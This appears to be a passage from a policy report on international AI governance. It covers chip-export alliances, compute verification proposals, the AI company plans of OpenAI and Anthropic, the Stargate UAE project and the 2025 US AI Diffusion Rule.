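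The country then joins the International AI Agency and brings its law into line with the agency's standards. At first the agency mostly reads documents, comparing what companies promised with what regulators and outside testers found. Later it may monitor data centres remotely. One method sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to reply in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. This method does not reveal the content of the work. Eventually inspectors visit to check that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

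If the agency finds the country compliant, members of the Secure Chips Agreement may sell it advanced chips in bulk. Each chip has its own identity number in a registry, which Belfield thought could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder has to account for it. To help confirm a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a signal and times the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip to another continent.

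If the country later shut out the inspectors, it would keep its chips but receive no new ones. Belfield thought this would hurt fairly soon, because chips become outdated within years or even months. He also discussed chips that would stop working unless suppliers regularly renewed permission electronically. The country could regain access by complying again.

Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to set up. Certification would become a condition of buying chips only in the last of the agreement's four phases, after the registry, the audits and the new hardware.

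Certification would not give the country a place in the joint training project either, which Belfield intended for close American allies. He based the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies receive access and contracts according to how much they pay. The data centres would be in the United States, which would consult its partners but probably make the final decisions itself. Allies could use the resulting models over the internet, or a licensed company in each country could hold a copy.

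Chipmakers might come to sell their newest chips to Belfield's project first, and perhaps only to it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google would then have to join to stay at the frontier. The project could absorb companies' most important work, whereas in the 5G era Rasser and colleagues had offered companies seats in working groups. Belfield ranked his project above private and purely national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

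### An inner alliance and a wider offer

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) thought AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and would then speed up their own development until they reached superintelligence, meaning they were far more intelligent than people. He expected the US government to take charge before superintelligence arrived, through something like the Manhattan Project. He saw an alliance mainly as a way to run this effort and limit what followed.

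Aschenbrenner proposed two arrangements. The first was a tight alliance of democracies to build superintelligence together. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and other close allies would contribute their industry. His precedent was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He hoped the allies would check American power as well as add to it.

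The second was an offer to a much wider group that included non-democracies. These countries would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and the alliance would promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. Aschenbrenner cited Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the same precedents that O'Keefe and Belfield used.

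The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for allies. As Belfield pointed out, Britain and Canada mostly contributed research and some scientists, had no say in decisions, and found after the war that the United States would not share the bomb. A government invited into Aschenbrenner's inner alliance might reasonably ask whether its right of consent would last once the Americans no longer needed its help.

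In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the same work, Aschenbrenner argued that the democracies should build first and negotiate later. He thought a two-year lead would let them pause for several months if a system looked unsafe, while with a two-month lead they would rush ahead. Once it was clear that China would lose, the alliance would offer it non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted non-proliferation and safety rules. That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would follow a similar sequence.

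This plan relied less than the other two on denying chips to China. Aschenbrenner believed that China could already make chips good enough for frontier training, at perhaps two or three times the cost, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres before chips did. He worried more that Chinese spies would steal American algorithms and model weights, so his alliance could survive some chip smuggling but might fail after a single theft.

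### Smuggling and the missing registry

Chip manufacture remains as concentrated as the three authors assumed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, found that a small number of factories still made virtually all high-end AI chips. Relatively few large data centres also held most of the world's AI computing power, although the number of chips in smaller countries was growing quickly. Barnett considered new production much easier to track than chips already sold.

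Belfield acknowledged that export controls encourage smuggling but replied that most assessments found the amounts small. That claim has since become harder to defend. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for locating chips, smugglers reportedly moved about $1 billion of Nvidia chips to restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers took the same route with false paperwork.

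The smuggled chips were worth about $1 billion, a small fraction of what Nvidia sells in three months. But Belfield estimated that a computing cluster for the GPT-5 generation would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, so the chips were worth about as much as a cluster at the bottom of that range. They probably went to many buyers, who would have had trouble combining them. Still, as Barnett argued, enough untracked chips could defeat the rules even if governments could account for nearly all the others.

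The law enforcement record also shows why Belfield put a registry first. Investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that export controls depend on verifying who uses a chip after its sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do either.

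Some of the missing pieces are being developed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built location verification technology, and a notice that a House committee had passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Barnett's plan would need a location check that ran continuously and resisted tampering, so that a chip could not work unless its location was verified. He proposed it for the next generation of chips, so detecting existing chips, including any already smuggled, would still depend on older methods.

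### Cheaper training and downloadable models

Belfield said his scheme would be much less attractive if developers learned to train powerful models with far less compute, or to spread training over many small sites. Research on both has continued. Barnett cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Even at the low end of this range, a threefold annual improvement, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. At the high end, a sixtyfold improvement, it would take about 3 × 10²², a tenth of what Belfield estimated for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In either case, a certified country would have to supervise many more companies, and an uncertified one would need far fewer chips to train such a model.

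Belfield and Barnett disagreed about the threshold. Belfield wanted it to rise over time, so that the rules would burden only the few companies at the frontier. Barnett thought it must fall as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Belfield's approach makes sense if a model is dangerous only while it is the most capable in the world, because defenders always have something better than the weaker models. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a pathogen, a rising threshold will eventually let dangerous models through. O'Keefe and Belfield both gave biological weapons as a central concern, which fits the second case better.

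Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A country that fails certification can therefore download and run a model it could not have trained. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the cost of training and the secrecy of new methods to leave only two or three leading developers, with open models a couple of years behind. By July 2026, open models trailed by only months on cyber tasks. One of the strongest came from China's Moonshot AI, which would not be bound by any rules the democracies agreed among themselves.

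Countries would still want advanced chips, because they need large numbers of them to serve a model to millions of people or to run many agents at once, and developers need them to compete at the frontier. The offer of chips may therefore remain commercially attractive for longer than withholding them keeps dangerous models out of reach.

Barnett drew a stricter conclusion from the same trends. He argued that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained at all, because nobody can prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. This problem also counts against one of Belfield's options for the joint project, in which a licensed company in each allied country would hold its own copy of the weights.

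### Whether Washington would share

Belfield gave the United States practical reasons to include its allies. A frontier data centre might soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and American companies depended on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If the United States tried to act alone, the allies could threaten to pool these resources in their own project. He did not think the threat was very strong, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

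Events so far give little support to the idea that these incentives are enough. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* against events up to 21 May 2026, Dubach found that most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course. Most of the political predictions had not come true. American AI companies had not merged their efforts, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and export controls had loosened. Aschenbrenner placed the decisive moment in 2027 or 2028, so some of his deadlines have yet to pass.

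The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended an approach closer to ordinary diplomacy. It wanted the Trump administration to keep a system of country tiers for chip exports, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage in deals with countries aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing. It warned that too much control would cut American companies off from large markets.

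In June 2026, the US government showed that it could withhold models as well as chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones. O'Keefe had wanted alliance members to decide such questions together, under rules that also bound the most powerful of them.

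### What outsiders would get

Countries would weigh even a generous offer against the alternatives. O'Keefe noted that many people in the Global South thought the IAEA's aid programmes had delivered less than promised, and that China might offer technology with fewer conditions. Belfield expected some countries to resent an agreement that allowed only certain countries to have advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has long drawn a similar complaint. He named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers who might object, but argued that once the agreement existed, even countries that had disliked the idea would want to keep their supply of chips.

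CNAS (2025) took the wish for independence seriously and recommended policies to counter it. It advised Washington to help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier compute of their own. It also favoured building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States. In return, it mainly asked these monarchies for security and a preference for American technology, whereas O'Keefe and Belfield had wanted laws on dangerous models.

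Barnett suggested another way to limit the risk of sharing, by selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them access to distant data centres over the internet. This would keep the hardware where governments could find it. It would also address O'Keefe's worry about members who take the benefits and leave, since a supplier can switch off a cloud account. For the same reason, the offer would not appeal to a country that wants its own data centre because it fears being cut off.

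*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, offered outsiders more than the 2024 designs did. It proposed a project modelled on Intelsat, the American-led international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, with benefits for non-members as well as members. Forethought reasoned that countries with something to gain from the project would have less reason to steal its models or race against it. But sharing benefits with non-members reduces the reward for joining, which weakens the pressure that O'Keefe and Belfield relied on to spread safety rules.

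### The danger of provoking a race

Critics of Aschenbrenner worried that his alliance would help create the race it was meant to win. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his story of an unavoidable race "performative", because governments that believe it will act in ways that make it come true. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied how states dealt with threats to humanity's survival in the twentieth century. Sears concluded that states failed to remove these threats because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than as a danger common to everyone.

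Aschenbrenner had predicted that government would control superintelligence, whether or not anyone liked it. He also argued against relying on a treaty. Arms control between nuclear powers could last because a few extra warheads made little difference to countries that already had thousands. With superintelligence, he thought, a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage, so neither side could trust an agreement while the race was close.

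His own account, however, gives a reason to doubt the alternative. He expected rivals to be strongly tempted to attack the leader's data centres before its lead became permanent. He would make China an offer only once China could see that it was losing, when that temptation would be greatest. He hoped the offer would prevent an attack, but Chinese leaders would have to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it with little risk.

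Belfield's design was less confrontational. The existing American controls denied China advanced chips whatever it did about safety, and he wanted to give China a way to earn them back. He also thought other countries would have less to fear from a joint project than from an American one, because the involvement of several allies and companies would make it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret. But he expected the International AI Agency to consist of American allies at first, and thought China would probably stay out. It is hard to see how China could earn certification from an agency it had not joined and had reason to distrust.

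Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work with Barnett at MIRI, proposed that the United States and China lead the coalition together. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until developers could proceed safely, while people kept using existing models. Barnett thought each power could bring its allies into such an agreement, although this would become harder if more countries reached the frontier or stopped siding with either power.

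Aschenbrenner's objection about cheating applies fully to this plan, and the plan's supporters rely on verification to answer it. They would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, with each side able to check the other's. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, which gave American and Soviet inspectors access to each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Small errors in counting warheads could be tolerated, but if training keeps requiring less computing power, smaller numbers of hidden chips will matter each year and the inspectors' job will get harder.

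## AI companies call for democratic AI and an allied compact, 2024 to 2025

From July 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that most needed advanced chips, began publishing their own plans for what a coalition of democracies should do, while researchers were designing alliances around the chip supply. The plans were addressed to governments, and in May 2025 OpenAI also started offering governments partnerships.

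### Altman's four tasks

On 25 July 2024, the Washington Post published "Who will control the future of AI?" by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman described two possible futures and wrote, "There is no third option," as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024). In the first future, the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits widely. In the second, authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their hold on power, make companies hand over user data and develop new cyberweapons.

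Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and set out four tasks, which Axios quoted. First, American companies and officials should stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. Second, they should build far more data centres and power plants. Third, Washington should practise "commercial diplomacy", making clear how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code other countries could keep in their own data centres. The fourth task was to set up some form of global governance.

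Altman suggested two very different models for that task, the IAEA and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might send inspectors into OpenAI's data centres. ICANN, which the US government established in 1998, coordinates the internet's names and addresses and does not carry out inspections. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a "general undertone" that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

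Americans would do most of the work in Altman's proposed coalition, and much of that work was construction. The day before the article appeared, Altman told Axios that state governments had to do more to provide data centres, power, water and manufacturing. Unlike the 5G-era alliances, the coalition depended first on how quickly the United States could build this infrastructure.

### The entente strategy

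Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, was mainly about what powerful AI might do for health and poverty. He was less hopeful about politics, because he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy and feared it would improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He therefore thought democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, so they could set the terms.

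His "current guess" at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. It would proceed in four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its AI supply chain, expands quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives it a clear lead, even if only for a time.
2. The coalition uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick.
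3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries. In return, they support its strategy to promote democracy.
4. As its support grows, its worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by accepting the same bargain and giving up their competition with the democracies.

Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He compared the third step to Atoms for Peace, as O'Keefe had done a few months earlier. In return, O'Keefe wanted members to pass laws against catastrophic risks, while Amodei wanted recipients to give political support. That condition would be awkward to set for a monarchy that wanted chips.

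The strategy depends on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one before rivals catch up. Building weapons and winning over most of the world's governments would probably take years, but by July 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A coalition might keep its military advantage for longer than that because it would have more chips to run its models on. But it would struggle to offer AI as a reward to countries that could download a model nearly as good.

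In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the idea "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A lead in AI helps a coalition only if it can control the systems it builds, and one weakness of the plan is that none of its four steps provides for slowing down if the coalition cannot. Aschenbrenner, whose plan followed a similar sequence, at least wanted a lead long enough to allow a pause of several months.

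Amodei acknowledged that his plan would be very difficult. It would require close cooperation between AI companies and governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the central demand of his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

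### A compact that changed its members

OpenAI first formally proposed an alliance on 13 November 2024, as the fourth of five ideas in a plan for American infrastructure (OpenAI, 2024). Despite its name, the "North American Compact for AI" was for "the countries of the Western Hemisphere", which would help one another obtain capital, supplies and skilled workers for AI infrastructure.

Over time the compact could grow into a global network of US allies and partners, which together would form an economic bloc large enough to compete with China's AI infrastructure alliances. OpenAI gave the example of "a Gulf Cooperation Council with the UAE and others in that region", which would build data centres with safeguards for the technology. Six Gulf monarchies have had an organisation of that name since 1981.

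The compact took up three sentences. It had no secretariat, voting rule or test of democracy, all matters on which *Common Code* had gone into detail in 2020. OpenAI wrote much more about its four domestic proposals:

- "AI Economic Zones", in which states and the federal government would speed up permits for power plants and other AI infrastructure.
- A National Transmission Highway Act to pay for power lines, fibre-optic cables and gas pipelines.
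- Government "backstops", such as promises to buy energy, that would reduce the risk to private investors.
- Use of the US Navy's experience with small reactors to revive civilian nuclear power.

OpenAI considered energy the most important condition for keeping America's lead. It cited estimates that about 700 gigawatts of solar power and more than 200 gigawatts of wind power were waiting to be connected to the grid. Including the Gulf states, which are rich in capital and energy, made sense for a compact meant to raise money and find electricity.

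Two months later, on 13 January 2025, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) presented a revised version of its compact, now a "Compact for AI among US allies and partner nations". OpenAI had dropped the North American label and the reference to the Gulf, and it now asked participants to agree to some common security standards. The document also recommended a US-led international coalition to work towards shared safety standards, but did not explain whether the compact and the coalition would have the same members.

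In its January blueprint, OpenAI also called for export policies that would let American companies share frontier models securely with allies and partners while limiting exports to "adversary nations". Allies would then build their own AI industries on American technology. OpenAI wanted buyers to choose American suppliers, unlike the 5G-era plans, which had tried to give buyers a wider choice.

OpenAI used the phrase "democratic AI" for AI shaped by values that it said America had always stood for, including a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. A European or Indian model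 could also meet the definition, but OpenAI seldom separated "democratic" from "American".

### Anthropic's complaint about Paris

In February 2025, Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The company wanted the next summit to address keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on jobs. It expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

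In the statement, Anthropic repeated the first step of Amodei's entente in diplomatic language. It argued that democracies had to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to establish global military dominance, and that governments should pay more attention to the AI supply chain, including chips, chipmaking equipment and cybersecurity. It did not propose a new organisation or name any members.

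Anthropic and OpenAI differed more over rules for AI companies. At least sixteen companies had promised to follow safety and security plans, and Anthropic said governments needed to enforce transparency about those plans. It also wanted governments to help measure dangers such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own, partly through independent testers. OpenAI's January blueprint instead proposed that companies voluntarily work with federal agencies to test their models, and that the federal government in return exempt them from state laws on the same risks.

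### What OpenAI offered governments

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries as part of Stargate, its data-centre venture with the American software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The company offered to help a partner government build data centres on its own territory, give its citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would contribute to the fund and invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase, each with one country or region, and would coordinate them with the US government.

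A partner nation would get a data centre at home and keep its data there, but it would not control the models. OpenAI said in a security paper published ten days after the launch that nobody would have access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It would also assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, since some advanced models might be unsafe to run in certain places. A government could therefore pay for a data centre and later find that OpenAI would not install its newest model there. The paper also committed partner nations to investing in Stargate in the United States and listed keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America among OpenAI's guiding principles.

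The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* concluded that the programme envisaged cooperation under American leadership rather than European independence. Countries that only wanted their data stored at home might accept this. A speaker at a panel covered by Fortune (2025) called the Emirati arrangement "probably as sovereign as it will get". A local data centre would do little to protect a government that feared losing access to the models.

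The programme also differed in form from the compact. Members of a compact would have obligations to one another and might set security standards together. Under OpenAI for Countries, each government negotiated separately with OpenAI, which Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, presented as a way to suit each country's needs. A government might get better terms this way, but it would have no say in OpenAI's agreements with other governments.

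Kwon said OpenAI would also work with countries that could not afford a data centre costing billions. According to OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*, the company later put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the programme and added education, health, training, cybersecurity and disaster relief. So for many governments, a partnership might involve teaching people to use ChatGPT but no new computing capacity.

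### The first project, in Abu Dhabi

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. Later that month, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States and become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. OpenAI estimated that the site could supply computing power within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

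Stargate UAE was to be part of a five-gigawatt campus that the two countries' presidents had unveiled during Donald Trump's visit that month. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would lead a group of American partners that would build and invest in the infrastructure. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, G42 would construct the data centres, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate them, Nvidia would supply the computing systems, and Cisco would supply networking equipment. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would own the site.

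In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, promised that the first phase of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were working on it. By June 2026 the target had slipped to the end of the year, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported.

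In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the fighting damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the Emirates was replacing the single campus with smaller sites around the country. Officials were discussing underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

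On 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the programme's first project, out of a planned gigawatt. Khazna was starting to test the equipment before regular use and was preparing the next phase. OpenAI had launched the programme nineteen months earlier.

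### "Democratic AI" in a monarchy

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, could not have met the membership criteria in *Common Code*. OpenAI nevertheless described the Abu Dhabi project as "rooted in democratic values" and part of a "democratically powered AI network".

OpenAI answers that "democratic" describes the AI and how people use it. At the programme's launch, it repeated the main points of its January definition, including the condition that governments should not use AI to amass control. Under that definition, a country without elections can still buy democratic AI. OpenAI also said it wanted to help countries that preferred "democratic AI rails" to authoritarian versions. In his statement on the Abu Dhabi project, in Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE*, Altman spoke of working with "allies and partners", a group that has long included monarchies.

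This answer is partly reasonable. A resident of Dubai who can use ChatGPT may learn things that a heavily censored chatbot would leave out, and Amodei had argued that uncensored AI could help people under repressive governments. If the Emirates would otherwise have bought Chinese systems, an American operator may also give outsiders more influence over how the country uses AI.

The weak point is OpenAI's own condition about governments amassing control. The company's security paper describes protection against theft, spying by insiders, tampering with supplies and cyber attacks. These measures protect OpenAI's property and may keep dangerous models from criminals or hostile states. They would not stop an Emirati ministry with authorised access from using a model to monitor residents.

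OpenAI's separate *Principles for national security partnerships* addresses misuse by partners more directly. OpenAI will not support uses that conflict with its principles, whoever the partner is, and may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if the conflict persists. This is a real penalty for work that the principles cover, but OpenAI would have to impose it on governments that might also be investors or hosts. In November 2026, Lee reported new agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies (*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). Funds from the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

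O'Keefe and Belfield would also have admitted countries that were not democracies, but only if those countries accepted rules on dangerous AI. OpenAI dropped the older requirement that members be democracies without replacing it with a safety law that outsiders could check. It asked its partners for investment and assessed new models itself.

### Whose interests the proposals served

A sceptic could read these proposals as a list of what AI companies needed. OpenAI asked for faster permits, more power lines, public guarantees for private investment and relief from state regulation. It wanted the US government to assure AI developers that they could train models on publicly available information, while publishers and authors were suing OpenAI for using their work this way without permission. It also wanted Washington to get other countries to recognise American standards "on behalf of the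 US private sector". By June 2025, OpenAI was applying the democratic label to electricity supply, in *Ideas to power democratic AI* (2025).

Maginative's *AI in America*, a commentary on the January blueprint, argued in its headline that the plan needed "a promise to match its ask". It noted that the frontier models OpenAI considered vital to national security were mainly the company's own speciality. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that expanding abroad would be one of the keys to making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off.

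The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with the data company Palantir. The entente's second step, using AI for military superiority, would increase demand for such military work. Keeping chips from China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of criticism. It said it wanted AI to serve "both the national interest and the public good", and cited the car industry as an example of the two coinciding. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, and OpenAI blamed the law for stunting the British industry. American governments built roads, and carmakers, workers and the country all benefited. OpenAI argued that private markets alone might not pay for all the infrastructure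 AI needed, so public guarantees would help create national assets. It warned that if America failed to attract the estimated $175 billion that global funds had ready for AI projects, the money would go to projects backed by China.

There is good evidence for some of this overlap. The theft of a frontier model would harm both its developer and the country trying to keep the model from its enemies. Belfield at Cambridge and others with much less to gain had also proposed that allies stay ahead in AI, and the RAND paper that Amodei cited suggests that the entente was not simply an Anthropic sales pitch. The transparency rules that Anthropic asked governments to enforce would have bound Anthropic too, which counts in its favour, although large companies can usually afford such rules more easily than small ones.

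The case is weaker where OpenAI wanted the public to carry a risk or give up a power. If a government promises to buy electricity from a new plant and demand for AI then falls, taxpayers still have to pay. If Washington overrides state laws in exchange for voluntary tests, the public loses binding rules and companies can still decline the tests. Neither measure needs an alliance, and competition with China does not show that OpenAI's terms were right.

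The claim about capital also looked less urgent within days. Later in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners, which included the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, announced that Stargate would aim to invest up to $500 billion in the United States by 2029. That was nearly three times the sum that OpenAI had warned might go to China. The partners had not raised all of the money, but they had made the plan without a compact.

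## Washington moves from ranking allies to selling to them, 2025

On 13 January 2025, the day OpenAI published its revised compact, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, and began selling American AI abroad through separate deals with governments. Both administrations wanted other countries to rely on American technology and wanted to keep the best of it from China. They disagreed about whether to limit how many chips friendly countries could buy.

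### How the diffusion rule worked

Earlier chip controls had applied mainly to China and other countries that Washington distrusted. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. The rule waived or tightened this requirement depending on where buyers were located and headquartered. In the preamble, the bureau warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits if vetted organisations ran such models securely.

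| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed partners | Eighteen allies and partners | No licence for companies based there | No licence for companies based there |
| Capped countries | About 120 others | Licence, with approval likely until the country reached its cap | Licence, with refusal likely |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, with refusal likely |

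The figure of 120 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The listed partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

All eighteen are democracies, and they include every foreign country that the D10, the T-12 and *Common Code* had in common. But *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House summary of the rule, describes them as having "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American interests. It does not list democracy as a criterion or use the word "democratic".

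Egan (2025), in the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, called the control on model weights the first attempt to regulate the flow of frontier AI software. The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Belfield's scheme, including models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. BIS exempted open-weight models, as well as any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. Each stronger open model, including a Chinese one, could therefore have raised the threshold and narrowed the control.

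An American company could still store its model weights in a capped country if it ran the data centre itself and met security rules. Customers there could continue to use the models over the internet.

### What the cap was worth in chips

American export rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI training chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16).

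Each capped country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that equals 50,000 H100s, the number the White House gave for "advanced GPUs".

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so the 50,000 allowed under the cap would draw about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the first 200-megawatt stage of OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI plans a one-gigawatt site there, a typical size for the largest AI data centres of 2026 and enough to power about 700,000 H100s, or fourteen times the cap. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each count for more than twice as much TPP as an H100, so a country buying those would have reached its limit at around 22,000.

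A country could obtain more than this in four ways:

- Small orders did not count. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the White House expected most orders, including those from universities and hospitals, to be below that.
- A government could double its country's cap by aligning its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States.
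- A company based in the United States or a listed partner could apply for "universal" status and build data centres in capped countries. It could put up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of them and 25 per cent in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half at home.
- A company from any country without an embargo could apply for "national" status. By 2027 it could own the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in one country, on top of that country's cap.

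Companies with either status had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff, report their chip holdings twice a year and meet detailed rules on physical security, including a ban on windows in server rooms. They also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression.

The cap was therefore partly an inducement, because a country could have a frontier data centre if the owner accepted American supervision. No government had come closer to the bargain that O'Keefe and Belfield proposed in 2024. But the American conditions covered theft, Chinese access and abuse by the buyer. They did not require a country to pass a law on dangerous models, and Washington wrote them without the shared decision-making that O'Keefe had wanted.

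### Allies below the top group

The list of partners excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members, as well as India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. A Polish company would have needed a licence for a large data centre even in Germany, because the exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters.

Poland's deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible", according to Egan. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security threat. Israel convened an emergency panel, and India indicated it would complain to Washington. The American cloud company Oracle, which wanted to sell abroad, suggested the rule would mostly help Chinese firms such as Huawei and Alibaba.

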